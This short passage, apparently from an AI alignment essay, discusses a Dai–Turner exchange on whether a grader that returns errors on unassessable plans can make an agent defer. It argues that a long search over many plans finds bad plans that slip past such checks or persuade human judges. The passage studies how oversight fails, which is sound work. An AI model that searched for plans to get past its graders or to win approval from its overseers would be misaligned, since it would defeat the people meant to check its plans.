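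Deferring works only if the agent detects that a plan is unfamiliar. Dai suggested to Turner that a grader could return an error whenever it couldn't safely assess a plan. Turner replied that the search would then favour plans that get past this check too. If a million bad plans outscore every good one and the check misses one bad plan in 10,000, about 100 get through, and the planner picks one of them without deferring. If the agent considered only a handful of plans, the same check would almost always stop all the bad ones.

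The person who receives the question is also a grader, so a plan found by a long search for high predicted approval may persuade them without being good. They may also have to judge a description of something nobody has seen. The contractors who scored the blurred apples could draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, but someone judging a clear and convincing plan has no blur to warn them that they might be wrong.
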